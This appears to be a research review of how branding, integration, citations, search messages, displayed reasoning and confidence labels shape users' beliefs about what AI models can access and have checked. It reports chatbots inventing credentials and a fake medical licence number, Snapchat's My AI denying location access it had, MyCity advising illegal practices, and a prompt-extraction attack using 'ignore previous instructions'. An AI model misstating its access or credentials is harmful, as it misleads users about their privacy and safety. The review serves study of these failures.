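The experiment can't confirm the second suggestion, because every group saw a government page. Testing it would have required showing the same chatbot on a page without government branding. BIT also asked about trust in AI generally, which is different from believing that a particular assistant's answers have official approval. Its account doesn't break trust down by design, so the effects of Arthur and the opening message on trust remain unknown.

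The groups with a chatbot were slightly less accurate than the control group and took longer, even though BIT found no inaccurate information when it reviewed the conversations. BIT attributed this to the chatbot distracting people from a short, clear page. A harder task might have produced a different result.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City made much bolder promises than the British government when it launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service. The NYC Mayor's Office (2023) promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". At the launch, Mayor Eric Adams said the city had limited the chatbot to sources it knew to be accurate, so the chatbot would give people "accurate and correct information" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023). A council member said business owners could now "ask government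 the question in real time and get an answer".

Adams made the same inference as the GOV.UK users who thought answers from GOV.UK pages couldn't be wrong. Restricting a model's sources keeps out misinformation from the rest of the internet, but the model can still misstate the information on the city's own pages.

In March 2024 journalists reported that the chatbot had told them businesses could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. THE CITY (2024), a local newsroom that co-published the investigation, pointed out that all of this was illegal, with rare exceptions for vouchers. Quartz reported that the answer about tips even cited the city's own information on payroll and tip reporting. When Quartz repeated the journalists' question about whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, word for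 word, the chatbot gave the opposite answer, which was correct.

Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that Mayor Adams acknowledged the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. His chief adviser compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that had also started badly. Earlier that month, the commissioner responsible for small businesses had told a panel that the chatbot had "garnered trust". The commissioner had also said "That can't happen to government" about an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about refunds.

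The city rewrote the warning on the page around the chat to tell users not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. A reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered "Yes". Evidently the deployment did not make the model's answers consistent with the warning, so a business owner who asked the chatbot instead of reading the page would have been misled.

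The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave different replies to identical questions. The city's technology office claimed it was over 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had used the wrong count of questions, and put the figure for August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. During July and August, users asked more than 2,200 questions but only 70 gave a thumbs up or down, and 50 of those were negative. People with a complaint may have been more likely to respond, but the office in effect counted everyone who gave no rating as satisfied.

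Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible budget savings, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the city had taken it down by 4 February. A notice on its page said the "beta test has ended".

The auditors' accuracy range for MyCity includes the 90% that the British team reported for GOV.UK Chat, but the two governments measured accuracy differently, so the services weren't necessarily equally good. Members of the public would have found it very hard to compare the services by their official logos, and they couldn't have used either logo to identify wrong answers. It is less clear what business owners believed about MyCity, because the launch speeches show only what officials encouraged them to believe, and the investigations show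 only what the chatbot got wrong.

### Expert titles

A professional title implies something more specific than a logo does. "Certified Financial Planner" implies that the adviser is trained and qualified, and perhaps that they have looked at the client's finances. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) separated the effect of a professional title from the effect of sounding like an expert.

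The researchers wrote advice for eight everyday money problems in three styles: the neutral analysis typical of an AI assistant, the structured principles of a financial planner, and the informal experience of someone on an online forum. The facts, figures and recommendations were the same in each. Each of the 285 participants, all US adults, read advice on four of the problems. Some saw the source labelled correctly, some saw it labelled wrongly and some saw no label. They rated each piece of advice on ten seven-point scales, including how knowledgeable the source seemed and how well the advice fitted the situation.

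The study reports differences as *d*, the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how much they vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Planner style against AI style, all label conditions | Planner style better on 9 of 10 ratings, *d* from 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Planner style against AI style, no labels | Planner style better on 8 of 10 ratings, *d* up to 0.60 |
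| Correct labels against no labels | Higher rating for fit only, *d* = 0.40 |
| AI style with a wrong label against AI style with no label | Higher ratings for fit and overall quality, *d* = 0.42 each |

Writing style mattered more consistently than the label. An assistant that writes like a financial planner could gain much of a planner's credibility without claiming to be one, and a rule that only banned the title would not prevent this.

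False labels still had some effect. AI-style advice with the planner label was rated 0.47 higher for both fit and overall quality than the same advice with no label, though Kapadia and colleagues caution against treating this as proof that the label caused the difference. As with the specialist televisions, the label seems to have improved people's opinion of identical material without a detectable change in how knowledgeable they thought the source was.

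The higher rating for fit is curious, because the advice contained the same facts about the same person whatever the label. Participants may have assumed that a planner would have looked into the person's circumstances, which would be a false belief about access. Or they may have felt better about the advice and so rated it higher. The study didn't measure what participants thought the adviser had seen. It also measured only their intentions after they read short texts, with no one's money at stake.

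### A chatbot with a medical licence number

Some chatbots explicitly use expert titles. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a site where people chat with customisable AI characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

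The investigator described feeling sad, tired and unmotivated. According to the complaint, the chatbot mentioned depression and said that assessing whether medication could help was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also said it had a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a British registration. When asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave a number, PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state. Pennsylvania argues that the company was practising medicine unlawfully. The law firm Dechert notes that a user had created the character.

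A precise detail can be good evidence, as when an assistant gives the last four digits of an order number and they match the customer's receipt. The licence number was just as precise, but a model can generate a plausible number whether or not a licence exists, and a patient would normally have nothing to compare it with. The number was useful as evidence only if someone looked it up in the state's register.

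White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reported conversations similar to those with Emilie on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. Characters on all five gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when a reporter prompted them. In some cases the reporter had first written a description to create a doctor character.

These cases show that chatbots will claim credentials they don't have, but not how many people believe them. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026, and many may have treated the conversation as fiction, since the profile cast them as patients. Both the investigator and the reporter asked about licences directly, so their conversations don't show how often such characters mention licences unprompted.

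### How much of this is due to the brand?

Some evidence counts against a general brand effect. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 people use Copilot, and the participants did not seem to base their trust on the Microsoft brand. But the group was small, and people can't always tell what has influenced them. For example, the viewers who preferred the picture on a television labelled as specialist presumably didn't realise that the label had affected their judgement.

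The GOV.UK and Copilot findings may both be right. The British government writes the rules that GOV.UK Chat explains, so its name is relevant to a question about tax, whereas Microsoft has no special authority on most of what people ask Copilot. If this difference explains the findings, Microsoft's name should matter more when people ask about a Microsoft account, and the GOV.UK crown should matter less when they ask for a recipe.

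The *Campus AI* study found higher trust in a university's chatbot than in ChatGPT, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the two products differed in more than their names.

A decisive experiment would give everyone the same assistant and the same answers, some of them wrong, and vary only the name and logo. One version could carry the GOV.UK crown, another the logo of an invented company with an equally polished design, and a third no brand at all. Half of each group should also read a sentence saying that the answers come only from published GOV.UK guidance. Without that sentence, the crown would act both as a brand and as a sign of where the information comes from, and the second is a sensible reason to trust the assistant more.

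The researchers would then need to ask about access as well as trust, for example whether the assistant can open the participant's tax record and whether anyone has checked its answer. They could also watch for requests such as "Has my refund been approved?" and record how often people accept the wrong answers or open the official page to check. With six groups of about 390 people, or about 2,340 in total, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between any two groups if 50% of one and 60% of the other held a given belief, at the usual 5% significance level. BIT recruited more than twice as many people.

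If the crown logo made people more likely to think the assistant could open their tax record, even after they had read where its answers came from, it would be creating a false belief about access. If the logo only made them trust the answers more, and reading the sentence about sources removed that difference, they would have been using the logo to infer, correctly, where the information came from.

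## Assistants built into other products

Building an assistant into an email program, an office suite or a messaging app can give it some of the access that a logo can falsely suggest. The screen usually doesn't show the limits of that access, so users have to guess, and they may underestimate or overestimate it.

These assistants often appear in places where people keep their own data. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collected 90 examples of AI features that companies had added to 53 existing apps and programs. Snapchat put its assistant at the top of each user's list of chats, in the same format as a conversation with a friend, and users couldn't remove it. In WhatsApp, the search bar that people had used to find contacts and old conversations now also led to Meta's assistant. Someone who types a question there might well assume that the assistant can search their old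 messages, since the search bar can. *Imposing AI* studied how companies push people towards AI and didn't investigate whether users believed this.

### From the stored record to the answer

Suppose an employee asks the assistant in their company's office software, "What price did we agree with the Leeds supplier?" The right price has to get through four layers to appear in the answer.

1. Storage. The host product, meaning the software that contains the assistant, must hold the price. If a buyer agreed it by phone and wrote nothing down, the assistant can't find it in the company's mail or files.
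2. Permission. The assistant needs the right to read the record. The contract may be in a folder that only the finance team can open.
3. Fetching. For each question, software has to pick out the relevant records. If 40 emails mention the supplier and the search returns the five best matches, the email with the revised price may come sixth.
4. Input. The relevant passage has to reach the model. Software may pass on the opening pages of a long contract but leave out the price list at the back.

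The employee can look in the mailbox or try to open the folder, but they can't see the assistant fetching material, and the results may differ from one question to the next. They may correctly believe that the assistant can read their email but wrongly assume that it has read the relevant message. Negative answers are especially hard to interpret, because "I found no agreed price" could mean that nobody agreed one or that the price was lost at any of the four layers.

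Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, is a common example. According to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), it combines language models with information from the web and from an organisation's files, emails and meeting transcripts. It has far more to draw on than the unconnected shop assistant, but an employee still can't assume that a given answer came from the company's records.

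Snap keeps what users send to My AI, Snapchat's assistant, and what they receive from it, but uses only the previous 24 hours of that content to generate replies. If someone mentions a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a recipe on Thursday, Snap would still have the message about the allergy, but My AI would not use that message to generate the recipe.

Users can't reliably find out about these limits by asking. In its lawsuit against Snap, the Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025) describes a test in which an investigator asked My AI whether it remembered their age. The chatbot replied, "I don't have your age on file", and offered to remember it. Snapchat asks for a date of birth at sign-up, so the company did have an age on file, whether or not it was true. The reply doesn't show whether the model ever received that date. If the 24-hour limit applied at the time, My AI could have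 used the investigator's answer for only a day.

### Copilot in the Edge browser

Seymour and colleagues studied a simpler kind of integration, Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. Copilot appeared in a sidebar beside the web page and could search the web or summarise the page. The researchers recruited 20 people at their university who had used other assistants, mostly ChatGPT, but not Copilot. Each session took about an hour and began with a demonstration, in which the interviewer asked Copilot for the day's weather in London and then for the UV index, without repeating the city.

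Participants then thought aloud while doing two tasks. They looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient of their choice, and they planned a weekend visit to a city, including transport, a museum and a restaurant. They had to start with Copilot but could follow its links. After each task, the interviewer asked participants why they thought Copilot had included that information, why it had chosen those websites, and what else it might have returned.

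Copilot's interface supported the common belief that it was a search engine by displaying a message such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" before each answer. Participants also commonly expected the same question to get the same answer later if the sources hadn't changed. That expectation is risky with a language model, even when its sources are fixed. New York's MyCity chatbot, for example, gave different replies to identical questions.

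Most participants thought Copilot chose its information by popularity, but they understood popularity differently. Some thought it took the top results from a search engine, and others that it looked for points that came up in many sources. One assumed that "they have the data from the amount of clicks" on each website. Another thought Copilot learned from other users' opinions of its earlier answers. These last two methods would require information that an ordinary outsider can't see. Both participants may have been right, since search companies can record clicks and ratings, but the researchers didn't check whether Copilot used either.

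Participants also applied their suspicions about search engines to the assistant. Some wondered whether companies had paid for their links to appear. When Copilot linked to Microsoft's own pages, many assumed that Microsoft had programmed it to favour them, and few objected.

Although Copilot was built into the browser, participants commonly complained that it had too little information about them to make good recommendations. One contrasted it with TikTok, which had data on the videos they watched and the places they followed, whereas they had to type everything into Copilot. The published interviews don't report anyone saying they assumed Copilot had tracked their reading, though that would have been an easy assumption because a browser handles most of what people read online.

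Participants trusted citations much more readily. For factual questions, a link was often enough to convince them, and they saw no need to open it if the answer seemed plausible. One participant did follow a link about the drawbacks of thyme, after deciding it looked legitimate because it came from an NHS trust. The link led to a training site where "Sage and Thyme" was a mnemonic for talking to people in distress. The participant was confused, but still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical.

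When participants wanted to check an answer, they often used a search engine, which is where they thought Copilot had got its information. A search can expose a claim the model made up, but it is less useful if the original web page was wrong, because it may find the same page again. The interviews can't measure how much the links increased trust, since everyone used the version with citations.

No participant asked Copilot how it generated its answers or what would happen to their data. Seymour and colleagues found this striking and suggested that products may need other ways to draw attention to this information. But neither task called for these questions, and the interviewers had declined to explain how Copilot worked. People might be more curious when using an assistant for their own purposes, especially if it has just mentioned information they didn't expect it to have.

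The sample limits what the study can show about other users. The participants' average age was 25, 17 of the 20 were women, and as students they were used to academic papers, where they could expect citations to support the text. Copilot ran on GPT-4, which is now weaker than newer models, and the researchers didn't control which version each person used. The weather demonstration also showed participants that Copilot could get live information, which probably encouraged the search-engine belief. Most importantly, both tasks used public information, so they didn't test what people think an assistant can see in their own files.

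### Third-party add-ons on Alexa

Integration can also hide which company is behind an answer. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, runs add-ons called skills, which by 2019 included more than 47,000 made by third parties. Alexa generally used the same voice for these as for Amazon's own functions, and the light on the speaker didn't show which was running.

*Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 237 people, 103 of them university students and 134 of them workers on Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. At the start, 62% agreed that Amazon programmed everything Alexa says, as did 69% of those who owned an Alexa device.

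The researchers then showed two videos and asked participants who would learn what the user had told Alexa. In one, a user added a rubber ball to an Amazon shopping cart. In the other, a third-party skill asked for a child's name before telling a bedtime story. The researchers then explained what third-party skills were and played ten more clips. For five, participants had to say whether the skill was Amazon's own or a third party's, and for the other five, whether a system message was real or fake. The table gives results for all participants and for the 41 frequent users, who had owned a device for at least a year and used it several times a day.

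| Clip | Response | Everyone | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber ball added to Amazon cart | Correctly said only Amazon would know | 46.8% | 65.9% |
| Child's name given to bedtime-story skill | Wrongly said only Amazon would know | 41.4% | 56.1% |
| Baseball scores | Correctly identified a third-party skill | 33.3% | 22.0% |
| Parental controls | Correctly identified a third-party skill | 3.0% | 4.9% |
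| "You seem to be disconnected from Wi-Fi" | Wrongly said the message was real | 88.6% | 92.7% |

The Wi-Fi message is the clearest case of a false belief about access. The researchers had written it into their own skill, which would have given it regardless of the connection, but it sounds like a report on the state of the device. Some students explained that the message fitted what Alexa does, and one claimed to have heard it before. The message also told users to hold down a button, which would have reset the device. A malicious skill could use the same trick to ask for a password.

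Major and colleagues were surprised that experience with Alexa often went with worse answers. The figures for the first two clips suggest that frequent users were more inclined to answer "only Amazon", whether or not it was correct. Converting the percentages back into numbers of people shows that 66% of frequent users said only Amazon would know about the rubber ball in the shopping cart clip, which was correct, compared with 43% of everyone else. For the child's name in the bedtime story clip, where that answer was wrong, the figures were 56% and 38%. Using Alexa every day may have strengthened frequent users' impression that they were dealing with a single company.

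That is only a possible explanation, and the group of frequent users was small. The gap on baseball scores could be due to chance, and they did slightly better on parental controls. They also all came from Mechanical Turk, so they may have differed from the students in other ways. Participants judged short clips instead of using their own devices, and the survey predates today's language-model assistants. But before judging the baseball, parental-control and Wi-Fi clips, participants read an explanation of third-party skills, and the researchers excluded people who failed questions about it. Not knowing that such skills existed is therefore unlikely to explain the mistakes on those clips.

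### Snapchat's My AI

My AI's replies could lead users to underestimate its access to their location. Snap introduced the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's models, to paying subscribers in February 2023 and announced in April that everyone on Snapchat would get it. Users found that it would tell them it didn't know where they were and then name the nearest McDonald's. Kahn and Robison (2023), in *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location*, reported that they had reproduced similar conversations.

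David An, a software developer and mathematics student, got My AI to reveal its system prompt by telling it to ignore its previous instructions and print the first lines. The prompt contained the user's city and local time, along with an instruction not to mention the location "unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue". When An asked directly, My AI replied, "I do not have access to your location information".

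Kahn and Robison concluded that Snap seemed to have instructed the chatbot to deny having access to location. But the instruction they quote only limits when the model should bring up the location. The model may have denied having access because many chatbots give that answer, often truthfully. Text extracted this way may also be inexact, but Snap confirmed that My AI could use location.

Snap's *An Explainer* (2023), published five days after Kahn and Robison's article, said the chatbot could access a user's location only if the user had already shared it with Snapchat. The chatbot could then use Snapchat's data on the user's location and nearby places, for example to suggest Italian restaurants. Snap's support page, as quoted by the website Attack of the Fanboy, described this data as "city-level" location plus "generalized distances" to places. My AI may therefore not have had a street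 address to give, but the statement that it had no access to location was false for anyone sharing theirs with Snapchat.

Snap's spokesperson had told Kahn and Robison that My AI was experimental and could "occasionally produce incorrect answers". In the explainer, Snap said it had updated My AI to make clear when the chatbot had a user's location and when it didn't. It also said that turning off location sharing might take a little time to affect the chatbot. Until it did, a user who had withdrawn permission would have been wrong to think the access had ended.

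Some users accused My AI of lying. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Kahn and Robison that lying requires intent, which chatbots don't have, but that it is "very reasonable" to expect a chatbot to give straightforward information about its privacy settings. Snap did show first-time users a notice that My AI might use information they had shared with Snapchat, but a user who remembered it would have had to decide whether to believe the notice or the chatbot.

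Snapchat's Ghost Mode, which hides a user's location from friends, creates a similar problem. According to a Snap help page quoted in the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's complaint, anyone who shares their location with Snapchat also shares it with My AI, "even in Ghost Mode". But when users switched the setting on in the app, Snap told them only that "your friends can't see your location". Utah argues that people would reasonably assume nobody was tracking them, particularly since Snap presents My AI as a friend.

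These are allegations, and a Snap spokesperson called them "misleading", Castle Country Radio reported. Utah says My AI collects location data by default, while Snap's *Privacy by Product* says that precise location sharing is off until the user turns it on. Neither the complaint's account of Ghost Mode nor the screenshots from 2023 show how many people were misled. The users who posted screenshots had noticed the contradiction, and those who believed the denial would have had no reason to post.

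### What employees believe about workplace assistants

Workplace assistants can access records more sensitive than a user's city, but little research examines what employees think these assistants can access. Much of the published work covers how people use the tools and whether they like them. *AI in the Enterprise* estimates that at least 82% of conversations in Microsoft 365 Copilot's chat are for work, and that more than a million companies use the product. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) reports on a trial at a large research organisation that gave 550 employees the same assistant in May 2024 and surveyed them on how useful they found it.

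The closest evidence comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 300 staff for six months in 2024. *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 27 of them. The questions covered productivity, ethics, satisfaction and how much control people felt they had over the data Copilot used.

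Some users believed Copilot had very broad access. "I just assumed it had access to everything, which is a bit concerning," one said. Another had been "caught off guard" when Copilot accessed something unexpected, and a third said it sometimes seemed to be "seeing things it shouldn't". Others trusted that their employer had put the right controls in place, or assumed they could control the access themselves but had never tested this. Several said they were unsure how to restrict what Copilot could read.

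Copilot can surprise an employee without exceeding its permissions. One employee, worried about privacy, remarked, "I never thought I had access to [this data]", which suggests they already had the right to open the material but didn't know it. Before Copilot, they would have had to go looking for it. An assistant that searches everything an employee is allowed to read can bring up forgotten or badly protected files, and the employee may blame it for a permission that somebody set years earlier.

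Bano and colleagues didn't compare these beliefs with Copilot's actual settings, so it's unclear which were wrong. They also didn't count how many people held each one. The IT department ran the trial and its staff carried out the interviews, which may have discouraged criticism of its safeguards. Copilot and the settings CSIRO uses may have changed since 2024.

O'Brien and colleagues, who studied the WildChat logs, say it would be valuable to find out what users of an organisation's own assistant misunderstand about which internal information it can access. They expect that having a language model read every conversation would cost too much, so they suggest using software to pick out likely cases first.

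Such a study would also need more than chat logs. The assistants on WildChat could not open web pages, so any request to read one was a possible sign of a false belief. In a company, an assistant may be able to fulfil the request "Summarise last month's board minutes" for the company secretary but not for a new recruit. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what each employee had permission to read on the day of the request and what the software fetched. They would also have to ask both employees what they had expected the assistant to find.

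## Citations, search messages and other signs of looking something up

The search messages and links that Copilot displayed in the Edge browser had a real basis, because Copilot does search the web. But a deployer can add the same signs to an assistant that hasn't looked anything up, and even when a sign is accurate, users may infer more from it than it shows.

| Sign | What it can truthfully report | What it leaves open |
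|---|---|---|
| Citation | Software found this page | Whether the page supports the answer, or reached the model at all |
| "Searching" message | Software has sent a search request | Whether the search found anything useful |
| Displayed reasoning | Text the model generated before its answer, or a summary of it | Whether that text is a full account of what produced the answer |
| Confidence label | An estimate of how likely the answer is to be right | Whether anyone or anything has checked it |
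| Long answer | Only that the model generated more text | Whether more research went into it |
| "I have checked" | A tool call, if one took place | Whether one did |

### How a link gets under an answer

Software can retrieve a page and place it in the model's input before the model answers. It can also wait until the model has answered from its training, then search for pages that resemble the answer and attach them as citations. A model can also generate a reference to something that doesn't exist, as ChatGPT did in *Mata v. Avianca*. These citations may look identical on the screen, but only a page that reached the model before it answered could have changed the answer.

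Users may take a link as a sign that an assistant looked something up. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American users of AI tools. One said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", although this person had previously followed links to websites that were fake or didn't exist.

### Do irrelevant citations raise trust?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) added citations to a chatbot's answers after it had written them. In March 2024, 303 people each asked the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Some of those shown citations got links from a Google search for pages relevant to the finished answer. The rest got links picked at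 random from those for other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. In a regression that controlled for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.12.

According to the paper's abstract, trust increased even when the citations were random. In the paper's regression, however, trust was only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The citation groups also waited slightly longer for their answers while the software searched, and the wait may have affected their ratings.

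Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over its number. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 did this at least once, but they checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than other people trusted answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73). This doesn't prove that looking at the address lowered their trust, since people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look. Seeing a random citation also didn't make participants noticeably more suspicious of the chatbot's next few answers.

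A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults nine answers to questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score out of 7. Links raised the score by 0.09, or roughly 0.08 standard deviations based on how much ratings varied from one answer to another, compared with about 0.17 for relevant citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

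Some of the links participants saw were broken or led to irrelevant pages, but this made no detectable difference compared with working links. However, the researchers replaced only one link in each altered answer, so participants could have clicked on another and found nothing wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that they would trust an answer in which every link was bad.

The effect of a citation on trust also depends on the type of question. *Trust Me on This* (2026) tested several ways of explaining answers built on retrieved documents. Naming the source raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions, and participants largely ignored it for subjective ones. A refund question is factual, so a link to the shop's returns policy might well increase a customer's trust, although the policy page doesn't show whether the shop has approved that customer's refund.

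### Sounding sourced without a link

An answer can also refer to "research" or "official guidance" without linking to anything. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) searched for such language in real conversations from WildChat and ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users of several assistants had shared publicly. Among 368,644 answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a relevant reply, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, and only 1.33% contained a web address.

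The true gap is probably narrower. A reviewer checked a small sample of the answers that the software had flagged and found that about a third were not real appeals to authority, which would lower 31.9% to about 21%. The published records also leave out some of the links that users saw. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers in the records contained a web address, although Perplexity is a search product known for citing its sources. Still, answers that appealed to authority were hardly more likely than others to contain a web address in these records.

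### "Searching" messages and waiting

A deployer can program a "Searching" message to appear when the model makes a tool call, or to appear for two seconds before every answer. The two look the same on the screen. If the unconnected shop assistant displayed "Checking your order" on a timer, a customer would have no way to tell that it had no access to orders.

The most closely related experiments studied visible effort and waiting, but didn't test whether people believed a search had taken place. In 2011 the business researchers Ryan Buell and Michael Norton described a "labour illusion", in which people value a service more when they can see the work behind it. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the effect in their experiments came from the display of work rather than the amount of work done, and longer waits added no value when the display was the same.

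*Worth the Wait?* also tested AI answers, varying their delivery but not their wording, and found that delivery alone changed the outcome. This matters for caching, where a deployer saves an answer and reuses it for the next person who asks the same thing. The same answer can then appear instantly, without the usual display of work.

People can also read effort into a pause. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave every participant the same model but varied how long it took to respond. Participants tended to interpret moderate pauses as a sign of thought. Trust stayed high even with 20-second delays, although participants then found the answers slightly less useful and some saw the wait as inefficiency. In real products, a pause may come from a database lookup, a long chain of reasoning or a busy server, and only the lookup would give the model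 new information about a customer's order.

Many chat products also reveal their answers word by word. Kereopa-Yorke (2025), in *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability*, argues that this typing effect creates a false impression of deliberation because the full answer exists before the animation begins. The interface alone doesn't show whether that is true. Language models generate text piece by piece, and a product can display each piece as it arrives. The animation is then a fairly accurate report of progress. It would be misleading if the product already had the complete answer and only simulated typing it.

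### Displayed reasoning

Reasoning models generate a long stretch of working before they answer. This text becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can influence what the model says, but it may omit things that affected the result or include steps that made no difference. Users of the leading commercial assistants usually see less than the full working. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary.

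Palod and colleagues tested whether seeing an AI's working helps people spot its mistakes. They gave secondary-school graduates eight problems each in maths, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants decided whether to accept each answer and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five versions of the task had 25 participants.

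| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the abstract, reasoning made people more likely to accept answers whether or not they were correct. The table doesn't support this for full reasoning, which raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points but didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call false trust, was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%. Each figure in the table rests on only about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.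 One such difference is the apparent drop in acceptance of wrong answers when people saw arguments on both sides.

Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. For the argument that the answer was right, 83% of ratings were positive, compared with 56.5% for the AI's full reasoning. But a different model had written that argument, aiming for clarity, after seeing the answer, so the argument could not have recorded how the first model got there.

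A convincing explanation can lead people to rely too much on an AI system's advice, even when the explanation is genuinely connected to the result. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge loan applications, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. The system could show, for example, which facts about the applicant had most affected its prediction. Some participants explored these explanations on a dashboard and others through a conversation. Both groups relied on the advice too much, and conversations powered by a language model made this worse. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do.

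### Confidence and the calibration gap

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and for multiple-choice questions researchers can use this to measure the model's internal confidence. Readers normally see only the wording. The cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared the two, according to a summary by UC Irvine (2025). They gave 301 people sets of 40 questions with a model's answers, on subjects from school level to professional level. Participants consistently overestimated how likely the answers were to be correct.

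The researchers call this mismatch between what models can answer correctly and what people think they can the calibration gap. They also describe a discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. To see why both matter, suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones and is perfectly calibrated, meaning its internal confidence matches how often it is right.

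| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal confidence | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Answers that are right | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Readers' confidence if every answer sounds sure | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Readers' confidence if the wording follows the model's confidence | 88% | 60% | 74% |

When every answer sounds sure, readers overestimate the model by 15 points overall. They overestimate it by 35 points on the hard questions and underestimate it by 5 on the easy ones, and they can't tell which answers to double-check. Changing the wording cuts the overall gap to 4 points and, more usefully, creates a 28-point difference between the easy and hard answers.

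Steyvers and colleagues tried this with phrases such as "I am not sure the answer is A" and "I am sure the answer is A", matched to the model's internal confidence. Readers' confidence followed the wording, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they were also more confident in longer explanations, even when the answers were no more accurate. In the example, if longer explanations raised readers' confidence from 85% to 90% on every question, the overall gap would grow to 20 points, and the model would still get 140 answers right.

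An assistant can be well calibrated without access to the records it is asked about. If a shop approves 19 refunds in 20, an assistant that can't see its orders could truthfully say it is "95% confident" whenever it tells a customer that a refund will be approved. The customer might take the figure to mean that the assistant had looked up the order. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed did take high confidence as a sign of checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Others took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

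### Which labels do people trust?

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a physics calculation, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. The answer was either right or wrong. One wrong answer recommended watering the plant every day, which would probably kill it.

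Some screenshots had no indicator. The others had one of the following:

- a small label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons representing sources
- source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree".

The confidence label drew the highest initial trust, followed by the source icons. Both drew significantly more trust than percentages, though the differences were small (*d* = 0.13 and 0.16), and neither differed significantly from no indicator. Percentages drew the least trust in the experiment, although most interviewees had said they preferred them for seeming more exact. Perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between any two versions after correction for multiple comparisons.

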